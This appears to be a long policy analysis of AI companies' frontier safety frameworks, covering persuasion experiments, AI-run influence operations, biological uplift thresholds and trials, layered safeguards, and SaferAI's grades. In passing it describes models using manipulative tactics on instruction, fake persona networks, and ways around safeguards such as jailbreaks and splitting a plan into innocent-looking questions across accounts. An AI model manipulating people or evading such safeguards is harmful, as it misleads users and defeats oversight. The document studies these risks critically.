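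The model used manipulative tactics when told to, and it could change both beliefs and behaviour. The effects varied by subject and by country, so a company that tests a model on British voters may learn little about its effect on Indian patients. The number of manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict how well the model succeeded. A company therefore can't rely on the easier test of counting tactics in a transcript, and has to find out whether real people change their minds.

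The study's measure of success includes people who were convinced by fair arguments, and the researchers couldn't ethically cause serious harm to see whether the model was capable of it. The comparison with cards also doesn't show whether AI is worse than a human con artist.

Some tests use no human subjects. *CogManip* (2026) compares the manipulative behaviour of 13 models by having each talk to GPT-4o, which plays the human, while another copy of GPT-4o acts as judge. This is far cheaper, and a company could repeat it for every release. But Akbulut and colleagues object that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind, and a simulated person may not react like a real one.

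### Influence operations in the real world

Reported influence operations have been less dramatic than the experiments. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert operations linked to Russia, China, Iran and a company in Israel. They used its models to write posts and comments, but OpenAI didn't think the models helped them reach a meaningfully larger audience. In 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 fake political personas and to decide when each should comment on or share a post. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral.

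These reports may understate the problem. Companies can describe only the operations they catch, and they can't see how people use downloaded models. The early operations also used AI mainly to write posts, while the experiments found large effects from conversation. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, political campaigns and covert operations now reportedly use AI for two-way conversations too. OpenAI was still finding new cases in October 2026, when it published a post on what it called "false front" operations.

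What the reports do establish is that people are already trying. That makes AI-assisted influence operations different from AI-assisted pandemics, which remain hypothetical.

### Should frameworks cover it?

The practical case against including misinformation is that a framework needs a threshold at which the company acts. A company can decide to hold back a model that gives a beginner real help with a biological weapon. It is much harder to justify letting a model shift opinions by 12 points but not by 14, especially when the effect depends on the country and the subject. Usual safeguards such as refusal also fit poorly. Refusing to explain how to make a virus doesn't affect most users, but a model that refused to make convincing arguments would be much less useful to teachers, lawyers and doctors. The same ability can also do good. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI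 talked people out of conspiracy theories.

Another objection is that limiting misinformation could lead to censorship, because somebody has to decide what is false, and a government could pressure a company to suppress claims that are merely inconvenient. This is a serious objection to rules about the content of a model's answers, but a weaker one to rules about methods, such as hiding who is speaking or running thousands of fake personas. Google's approach is closer to a rule about methods, but its definition of manipulation includes misrepresenting facts, so it still requires some judgments about what is true.

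People who want misinformation included argue that frameworks give too much weight to how bad a harm would be and too little to how likely it is. Influence operations are already happening. Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that low-level harm to many individuals may add up to large-scale harm to a society. A criterion that requires sudden harm will always miss this cumulative harm. Meta accepts part of the argument. It says that some catastrophic harms unfold gradually and that it deals with them through other processes.

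On the present evidence, the case for testing how persuasive models are is stronger than the case for a threshold that blocks a release. Researchers can now measure persuasion well, and the results were surprising enough that governments and the public would benefit from seeing them for each new model. OpenAI's existing Research Categories would suit this work, because they would commit the company to developing tests and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. A fixed limit would be premature while nobody knows what level of persuasiveness is dangerous.

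We lack evidence about the effect of a whole campaign. Suppose 5% of voters have a long conversation with an AI model, and one in 25 of them switches from one candidate to the other. That moves the margin by 0.4 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close election. If 30% of voters have the conversation, the margin moves by 2.4 points. Laboratory experiments can help to estimate the share who switch, but they can't show how many people will talk to a stranger's chatbot, whether the effect lasts, or how much of it disappears when the other side uses AI too.

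A field experiment could answer some of these questions. An openly identified campaign, such as one encouraging vaccination, could offer AI conversations to people in randomly chosen towns and, several months later, compare vaccination records there with those in other towns. A difference of several percentage points would make it hard to keep treating persuasion as too diffuse to measure, while a difference close to zero would make OpenAI's decision much easier to defend.

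A large effect would show that AI can change what a population does, but people would still disagree about whether a stolen election belongs in the same framework as a pandemic. OpenAI's definition of severe harm counts only deaths, injuries and financial losses, so a stolen election would not qualify on its own.

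## How a biological threat becomes a threshold, a test and a safeguard

An engineered pandemic meets every criterion companies use to choose which risks to include, and frameworks cover biological weapons in more detail than almost any other risk. Even for this risk, companies have to make decisions with limited evidence.

### Novices and expert teams

A threat model for biology starts with an attacker, usually a novice or an expert team. The novice might have a science degree but little laboratory experience, and want to copy an existing weapon. The expert team has trained biologists, money and equipment, and might want to make something worse than any known weapon.

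A model could give a novice knowledge that thousands of specialists already have, so more people could attempt a known kind of harm. An expert team already has most of that knowledge, so a model would help it only by supplying very rare expertise or new ideas. That help could increase the maximum harm anyone can cause.

Some invented numbers show why companies worry about both novices and experts. Suppose 100 groups of novices try to make a weapon each year, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and a success kills 1,000 people. That averages 10 deaths a year, and a model that made success ten times as likely would raise the average to 100. Suppose also that a single expert team has a one-in-1,000 chance of success each year. If a model raised the toll of a success from 1,000 deaths to a million, the average would rise from one death a year to 1,000. Nobody knows the real numbers, so companies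 can reasonably disagree about which attacker deserves more attention.

Companies agree most about the threshold for helping novices. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Its *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety thresholds found that all six had some version of a threshold for significant help to people with limited scientific expertise. It also warned that information alone may not get an attacker past practical obstacles, such as finding a laboratory and dangerous materials, so it recommended using the threshold mainly to decide when a model needs more assessment or more safeguards.

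### Four versions of the threshold

Anthropic's two biological and chemical thresholds are known as CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. OpenAI's are High and Critical.

| Company | Help for less skilled attackers | Help for experts, or with new weapons | What the company compares the model with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | CB-1: can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain and use weapons with catastrophic potential | CB-2: can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of novel weapons | For CB-2, the best AI models of 2023 |
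| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can complete the whole process itself when connected to equipment | For High, the tools of 2021 |
| Google, April 2026 | Gives "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | No separate threshold | A world without generative AI |
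| Meta, April 2026 | Known, medium-impact weapons spread to people with low or moderate skills | Highly skilled groups obtain high-impact weapons, whether known or novel | Existing tools without general-purpose AI |

OpenAI and Meta define "Critical" differently. OpenAI's level describes what a model can do, while Meta's also depends on whether the company can control the danger. Meta rates a model High if releasing it could substantially contribute to one of the company's threat scenarios. It rates a model Critical if merely continuing to develop it could do so, or if releasing it would uniquely enable a scenario and no safeguard could reduce the risk enough.

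Anthropic describes the expert team in the most detail, as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. A model crosses CB-2 if such a team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon must also be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". A year earlier, the equivalent threshold referred to state programmes with moderate resources.

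Google's critical level covers attackers with low to medium resources, so it could miss a model that helps only a well-funded team. But in April 2026 Google added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm, which should catch some dangerous models earlier.

The choice of baseline can also decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose 5% of novices can complete some task with the tools of 2021, and each of the next four models raises the share by three percentage points. A company that compares each model with the one before may never call a gain significant, even though the success rate has risen from 5% to 17% since 2021. The Frontier Model Forum recognizes that a fixed baseline would reveal this cumulative rise, but thinks it may become too rigid as the world changes. If novices can already get the same help from ten other products, a company's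 new model adds less danger than a comparison with 2021 suggests.

### What the tests measure

The cheapest test is a knowledge benchmark, a written exam for the model. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, contains practical problems that virologists meet in the laboratory, and the leading model in 2025 outperformed 94% of the expert virologists who took it. A company can run this kind of exam on every new model and compare the scores. But a model that answers an expert's question well may be less useful to a novice who doesn't know what to ask, and no written exam tests whether someone can carry out the procedure.

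In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge whether its answers would work. They can follow up on unexpected ideas that a fixed exam would miss, so the method suits thresholds for expert teams. It is a less reliable guide to how much the model would help a novice, because a virologist notices the model's mistakes and asks it to try again, while a novice might spend a month following bad advice.

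An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps people. Researchers give one group a model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they do. This test matches the wording of the thresholds most closely, but it is slow and expensive, and researchers can use only safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones.

Companies combine these tests because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, one result is unlikely to show clearly that a model has crossed a threshold, and nobody yet knows which combination would. Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn it that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google decides the model is still far from the critical level, the company may change the alert threshold. That makes sense if the test was too easy, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether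 the change made the alert more accurate or just less sensitive.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with this kind of laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. About half were studying a biological science, which means many participants knew more biology than the average person.

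The researchers randomly gave 77 people access to the internet and AI models, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and ran without the usual misuse classifiers. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each came from.

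The main outcome, chosen in advance, was whether a person completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). This difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse at the tasks, since two more completions would have put the AI group ahead.

The trial's weakness was that almost everyone failed. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

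The partial results look better for AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the internet group, compared with 55% of the internet group. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Because so few people had completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. They estimated a probability of about 85% that AI helps at all. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

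The trial therefore neither proves uplift nor rules it out, but it makes a very large effect, such as a tenfold increase, look unlikely for these models and users. A smaller effect could still matter if it built up over many steps. If AI made someone 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each of five independent steps, they would be more than five times as likely to complete all five. But the trial showed no sign of this build-up, since the researchers' estimate for completing the three core tasks together was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

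The trial could have overstated the real danger, because participants were given a laboratory and supplies that an attacker would need to find, and they didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. It could also have understated the danger, because participants could use AI only during the sessions and many used it badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it. The AI group lost some confidence in the models during the trial, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

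The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and was consulted on parts of the design, but it had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main outcome before the participants started work.

### A much larger effect on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much bigger effect when the tasks needed only a computer. Novices worked on difficult questions, research papers and programming problems related to biosecurity, spending up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. With AI, their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%.

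The study's headline result is that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The ratio of the accuracy rates themselves, 17% to 5%, is about 3.4, which is still a large improvement.

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets where the two were compared. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use AI, while the novices had ample time. The study was also small. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, and another 47 people did the longer technical tasks. A few participants found some of the published questions online.

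AI didn't help on one of the eight sets of tasks, a virology design problem, where people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect it provided the help that AI would otherwise have given. This result is weak evidence because the instructions also had problems and some models refused to help.

The two trials suggest that AI gives novices a lot of help with finding and understanding information, but less with doing the work by hand. That is reassuring if manual skill is the main obstacle to making a weapon. However, the trials are hard to compare because they differed in their participants and in how they measured success. People may also get better at using AI. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using them, so the novices weren't getting everything the models could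 offer.

Both trials used models from 2025, and companies have released much stronger ones since. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

### Acting before the answer is known

Anthropic calls its promises to add safeguards at a threshold *if-then* commitments. The trials show that a company may be unable to tell whether the "if" part is true, so companies have sometimes added safeguards when they couldn't show that a model was below the threshold.

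OpenAI's Astra model is a recent example from computer security. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber abilities. Before it had finished testing, it paused the work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had taken the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announcement of 1 September put the model at the Critical level, which justified the precaution.

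Anthropic has also acted on limited evidence. Zhang and colleagues report that its own trials with Claude 4 found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to protect Claude Opus 4 more strictly. They note that earlier uplift studies had extremely small samples, of perhaps eight to ten people. Anthropic's doubts about the lower threshold, CB-1, seem to have shrunk since then. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary, reports that the company judged its Mythos Preview model to have "likely crossed" that threshold.

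The argument for precaution is that a missing safeguard could contribute to a catastrophe, while an unnecessary one costs money and frustrates some users. Suppose a company thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that its model has crossed the threshold, and that a missing safeguard would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary one. It should add the safeguard, even though the model is probably safe without it.

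This reasoning is easier to act on at the lower thresholds. A company with millions of users can tolerate a filter that blocks some biology questions. OpenAI's Critical level also applies during development, so a precaution there can delay the company's own research. The stakes are higher at that level, but the company is also more tempted to decide that its model hasn't crossed the threshold.

Once a company assumes, as a precaution, that its model could help a novice, the public needs to know less about the model's exam scores and more about whether the safeguards would stop that novice. Anthropic has moved in this direction. Its policy now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, because the company can't yet specify which tests would settle the question. It admits that developers may have very different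 ideas of what makes a good argument.

### Types of safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on preventing biological misuse divides safeguards into five groups, most of which have known weaknesses.

| Purpose | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what the model knows | Remove dangerous biology from its training data | The same knowledge may help to develop vaccines, and the model may work out what is missing |
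| Change how it behaves | Train it to refuse dangerous requests | Users can find wording that gets round the training, known as a jailbreak |
| Detect misuse | Use a classifier to screen questions and answers, or look for suspicious patterns in an account | An attacker can split a plan into innocent-looking questions or spread it over several accounts |
| Control access | Verify users' identities, or start with a small group of trusted users | Verification can exclude legitimate users, and monitoring gets harder as access expands |
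| Help others to defend themselves | Share information about threats with governments and other organisations | The benefit depends on what those organisations do with it |

Companies use several layers because each one is imperfect. Suppose refusal training, a classifier and account monitoring each stop nine attempts in ten. If they fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the attempts that beat one layer also beat the others, one in ten gets through. Testing the layers only separately would therefore make a company overconfident, so it also needs to test them together.

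Anthropic promises to keep classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. For models that cross CB-2, it plans to cover more kinds of use with protections at least as strong. It also plans to identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them.

Frameworks also set security levels for a model's weights. Google recommends a moderate level for a model that crosses its CBRN threshold, the same level it recommends for harmful manipulation. It accepts that a leak could be highly damaging, but it thinks the poorly resourced attackers who would gain most from the model probably couldn't steal it. A more capable thief could still steal the weights and publish them.

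For models that cross CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly equal to level 4 on a scale from RAND, a research organisation, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard unless its competitors do. Its planned safeguards for the most dangerous biological models are therefore weaker than those it thinks the industry needs.

### How strong is strong enough?

Companies measure safeguards mainly by attacking them. Testers send a protected model dangerous requests and count how many it refuses. Outside hackers can also earn rewards for finding jailbreaks. Google also considers how widely it plans to release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what rival models can do.

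The comparison with rivals is risky. If another company has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little danger. This can be true of one release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

Anthropic's minimum standard for its classifiers is the robustness of its first Constitutional Classifiers, an earlier version of the same safeguard. This should keep the safeguard from getting weaker, but attackers will improve. It would be more informative to report how long a skilled attacker needs to find a jailbreak and how much useful help the jailbreak provides. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post by a critic of the company, makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's safeguards. It praises their direction but says they leave it "very unclear what level of assurance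 would suffice".

There is some evidence that safeguards were weak in 2025. Almost 90% of the participants who used AI in the computer-based trial gave no sign of trouble with them. This doesn't prove that the safeguards would have failed against a real attack, because many of the tasks were exam questions with legitimate uses, which a company might not want its model to refuse. But the participants were novices, and an attacker could be more persistent.

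### Do the thresholds track real danger?

All these thresholds depend on a word such as "significantly" or "meaningful" that no company defines with a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat, or all of them. Even if Hong and colleagues had found that AI made people exactly 1.4 times as likely to succeed, nobody could say whether the models had crossed a threshold.

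The same post argues that misuse is a fairly small danger when a company runs the model on its own servers, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse before anything large happened, and the company could then withdraw the model. This seems reasonable for crimes that people repeat, such as fraud. It is less reassuring for a contagious disease, because the first successful attack might also be the largest. A company also can't withdraw a model once someone has downloaded it.

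Planning for a pandemic may also lead companies to neglect other weapons. CB-2 nominally covers chemical weapons, but it is hard to see how a chemical attack could do as much harm as COVID-19, so in practice the threshold is almost entirely about biology. CB-1 has no such comparison, so it is more likely to cover a chemical attack that kills hundreds of people. In May 2025, Anthropic's voluntary thresholds also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, but by July 2026 they named only chemical and biological ones. The company's legal compliance framework still covers all four.

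The emphasis on pandemics is defensible, because a contagious disease can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it and a chemical can't. The evidence is a bigger problem, because both trials dealt with biology, yet OpenAI and Anthropic put biological and chemical weapons under the same thresholds. A model's ability to help someone grow cells is weak evidence of how much it would help with a chemical weapon, so companies need separate tests even if they keep a shared threshold.

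#### The cost to legitimate researchers

Safeguards can block scientists who are trying to prevent the harms that companies fear, because a vaccine researcher may ask some of the same questions as an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum warns that filters can produce a high rate of false alarms.

Even an accurate filter would block far more innocent conversations than dangerous ones, because attackers are so rare. Suppose ten of the next ten million conversations with a model come from people who want to make a weapon. A filter that catches 99% of them and wrongly blocks one innocent conversation in 1,000 would stop nearly all ten attackers, but it would also block about 10,000 innocent conversations. Biologists would have a far higher share of their conversations blocked than people asking for recipes.

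Exemptions for trusted scientists can ease this problem. Anthropic's policy includes them, and OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes Rosalind Biodefense, a programme announced in May 2026 that helps trusted developers work on defences against biological threats. But students and small companies will probably find it harder than well-known university laboratories to prove that they are trustworthy.

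Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but false answers could deter attackers more effectively than refusals, because an attacker who gets a refusal knows to try something else. But false answers would do more harm than good unless a company could identify attackers almost perfectly. A scientist mistaken for an attacker might waste months on false advice, or hurt someone, without ever learning that a safeguard was responsible, whereas after a refusal they could look elsewhere or apply for an exemption.

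### The trial that would settle most

The most useful next step would be a larger version of the laboratory trial, with current models and three groups. One group would have only the internet, another AI without safeguards, and the third AI with the safeguards that ordinary users get. The difference between the first two groups would measure the model's uplift. The difference between the last two would measure how much of that uplift the safeguards remove, which matters more now that companies add safeguards as a precaution.

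The trial would need many more people. If 6.6% of the internet group succeeded again, a standard calculation suggests that researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. They would need fewer if they chose progress through the intermediate steps as the main outcome in advance, because far more people get part of the way. Participants should also have more practice with AI, because a determined attacker could take months to learn how to use it well.

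Companies should state before the trial what size of effect they would count as significant. Otherwise, both sides could claim that the same result supported them. If a company chose a doubling and the whole plausible range came out below 1.5 times, it would be hard to argue that the model had crossed the novice threshold. If the whole range was above double, the company would know that it needed the safeguards and would no longer be applying them as a precaution.

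This trial would provide little evidence about expert teams and novel weapons, and asking a team to design such a weapon would be unethical. Researchers could instead give teams of recent PhD graduates a difficult but harmless design problem that normally requires a leading specialist. Some teams would work with a specialist, some with a model and some with neither. If the teams with a model did about as well as those with a specialist, Anthropic would struggle to argue that the model was below CB-2.

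## How precise the published frameworks are

Words such as "significantly" make it hard to tell whether a model has crossed a biological threshold. Companies describe most other risks, and their own duties, in similarly vague terms. A precise framework would let an outsider predict what the company will do after a particular test result, and check later whether it did so. Some promises allow only one of these. If a company promises to test every model for cyber abilities before release, an investigator can look for the test records, but nobody can predict what the company will do if the results are alarming. If it promises to hold back any model that is "too dangerous", readers know what should happen, but the company decides which models qualify.

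### SaferAI's grades

SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, examined how much the twelve published frameworks commit companies to do. For its study, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria include whether a company has stated the most risk it is willing to accept and whether it has said how often it will test its models.

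The researchers scored each company on every criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary), for a total of 780 scores. They gave more weight to criteria they thought mattered more, and marked companies down for writing "we may" instead of "we will". The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Identification covers how a company finds risks and works out how those risks could cause harm. Analysis covers how much risk it accepts and how it measures that risk. Treatment covers safeguards, and governance covers who makes decisions and who can challenge them.

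| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
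| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best of peers | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The scores are low partly because SaferAI set an aspirational standard, based on industries that had decades to develop their practices. The comparison between companies is more informative, although SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

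The last row needs some explanation. SaferAI took the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion, then combined those scores using the usual weights. Here is an invented example with two companies and three equally weighted criteria:

| Criterion | Company A | Company B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says how often it will test models | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Protects staff who report problems | 0% | 75% | 75% |
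| Searches for unknown risks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 30% | 25% | 55% |

A company that copied the better of the two companies' practices on each criterion would score 55%, almost twice Company A's score. This wouldn't help with the third criterion, because neither company has a practice for it.

A framework that matched the best of the twelve on each of the 65 criteria would score 54%, three times the median. This suggests that most companies could write much better frameworks using only what others have already published. The 54% is probably a little too high, because picking the highest of twelve scores also picks out any that the graders set too high. Also, 16 of the 65 best scores came only from companies outside the group SaferAI considers the frontier leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company that is unlikely to build a dangerous model soon can promise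 a lot without having to do much about it.

The best-of-peers figure is much higher for governance than for analysis. Companies can borrow audit functions and risk committees from banking, which makes many governance gaps look like a choice. SaferAI suggests that good methods for analysis may not exist yet.

### Where the frameworks are weakest

Hardly any company promises to look for risks that nobody has listed. Nine of the twelve scored zero on this criterion and the other three scored 10%. OpenAI did better in its earlier framework, from 2023, where it promised a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk and admitted that its existing list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Meta scored well on a related criterion because it promised to test for new dangers.

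Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. Several describe how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe, and xAI gives a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. But none gives a probability for the harm. A company that considers 100 deaths catastrophic might accept a one-in-ten chance of causing them, or only one in a million, and readers couldn't tell which from its framework.

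Safeguards against losing control of a model scored even lower, with a median of 6%. Companies mostly describe research they hope will work. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" to models that reach its most worrying level of misalignment. This vagueness is easier to excuse than a missing risk tolerance, because a company can't specify a safeguard that nobody has invented. But it could still say what it will do if it builds such a model before it has the safeguard.

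The other weak area is independent oversight. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior officer responsible for this kind of risk. Seven companies did not mention internal audit, and only OpenAI and Naver clearly assigned a board committee to oversee these decisions. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

Even companies that say they will stop often leave themselves room not to. Four companies shared the highest score for a commitment to halt development, which was 50%. One of them, xAI, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it found the risks "material and unjustifiable".

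### What the grades leave out

SaferAI scored documents, so a careful company with a short framework could rank below a careless one with a detailed framework. Companies also earned points for having a process, whether or not the process was any good. For example, a company could score highly for defining clear thresholds even if it set them so high that no model would ever cross them. The scores involve judgement, although SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind each one so that readers can disagree.

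Other graders ranked the companies differently because they measured different things. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but the AI Lab Watch scorecard gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also ranked Google higher. Its December 2025 edition had 33 indicators, many of them about things outside the framework. Google seems to do more safety work than Meta but to promise it less firmly, which would explain the different rankings.

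SaferAI's scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite and the revisions Meta and Google made to their frameworks that April. Nobody seems to have regraded the new versions on the same 65 criteria. The institute's 2026 index is more recent, but it covers only nine companies and can't replace a clause-by-clause comparison.

### How to write a clause that outsiders can test

In the method SaferAI recommends, a company first states its risk tolerance as a probability and an amount of harm, such as less than a 1% chance a year of causing over $500 million in economic damage. It then chooses a key risk indicator, a measure such as a test score that shows when the danger is rising, and pairs it with a key control indicator, which measures whether the safeguards are working. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own. If it can't, the company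 stops until the safeguards are good enough to meet that threshold.

Suppose a framework contains the clause "We will apply appropriate safeguards if the cyber risk is severe." The example of the criminal gang that wants to shut down a power company can show how to rewrite this clause so that an outsider could test it. The numbers are invented.

| Part of the clause | Testable version |
|---|---|
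| "Severe" (risk tolerance) | The company accepts at most a one-in-1,000 chance a year that its model enables an attack causing more than $500 million in damage |
| "If the cyber risk is" (risk indicator) | With refusals switched off and a published set of tools, the model breaks into a copy of a power company's network in at least two of 20 attempts |
| "Appropriate safeguards" (control indicator) | With safeguards on, no more than one in 200 teams of testers playing the gang, each with 100 hours, can get the model to carry out the attack |
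| "We will apply" (consequence) | Until the safeguards pass, only vetted security firms can use the model, and the company publishes both results within 30 days |

An outsider who learns that the model succeeded in five of 20 attempts can now predict what should happen. An auditor can check how many teams took part and who had access to the model in the meantime.

The company also has to explain why these safeguards would keep the risk within its tolerance. Suppose it expects 20 gangs a year to try such an attack, and thinks an unprotected model would give each a 1% chance of success. That averages 0.2 successful attacks a year, which is 200 times the company's tolerance. If the safeguards defeat all but one gang in 200, the average falls to 0.001 a year, which meets the tolerance. The 20 gangs and the 1% are guesses, but a police cybercrime unit can dispute them if they are published, whereas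 the word "severe" is too vague to dispute.

Testing the safeguards this thoroughly would be expensive. To be 95% confident that no more than one team in 200 would get past them, the company would need to have about 600 teams try and see them all fail. At 100 hours each, that is 60,000 hours of skilled work for one threat. The company could automate some of the testing, or accept weaker evidence and say so. But the cost may partly explain why no company scored above 10% for putting numbers on its safeguards against misuse.

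Some companies have written parts of a precise clause. Under OpenAI's framework, one sign that a model has reached the Critical level for self-improvement is that it makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. METR found that Magic and xAI put much more weight on numerical test scores than most companies. Both still scored poorly overall, because a number for one part of the clause is of limited use without the other parts.

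The European Code of Practice already requires companies that sign it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The public may see only a summary, so these companies may have written more precise thresholds for European officials than they have published.

### How companies have loosened their wording

A precise commitment is useful only while the company keeps it in the framework. SaferAI examined two companies' 2025 revisions and found that both had replaced firm commitments with looser ones without clearly explaining why.

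In its February 2025 draft, xAI said that outside testers would try to break its safeguards and that it would notify law enforcement immediately in some cases. In the August version, it said only that it "may" do these things. It also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. By then, its Grok 4 model had scored above the thresholds for cyber abilities. xAI didn't justify the change, so readers can't tell whether it had a good reason, such as finding that the tests were poor measures of danger, or just wanted to release the model.

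Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0. In version 2.0, one threshold for automated AI research gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 pace of progress. Version 3.0 referred only to "substantially accelerating" progress compared with historical rates. Google also stopped naming the three internal councils that reviewed its decisions and referred instead to an "appropriate governance function".

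In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, its security standard for models that could help novices make weapons, and gave its reasons. Previously, the only insiders the standard excluded from the threats it covered were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The new version excluded any sophisticated insider and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. Few employees would be able to steal the model anyway.

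The argument has a gap, because one employee could steal the weights and post them online, which would also give large numbers of people an unprotected model. Anthropic may have considered this and thought it too unlikely to matter. Readers can at least see Anthropic's reasoning and object to it, which they can't do with xAI's changes. Anthropic's website described the change as "a minor revision, amending a footnote", which understates its significance.

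OpenAI's framework may be next, but the rewrite reported in August 2026 doesn't seem to have appeared yet.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced a long-standing pledge with promises that depend on what the company's competitors do. Anthropic had promised to pause developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called this a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without such safeguards.

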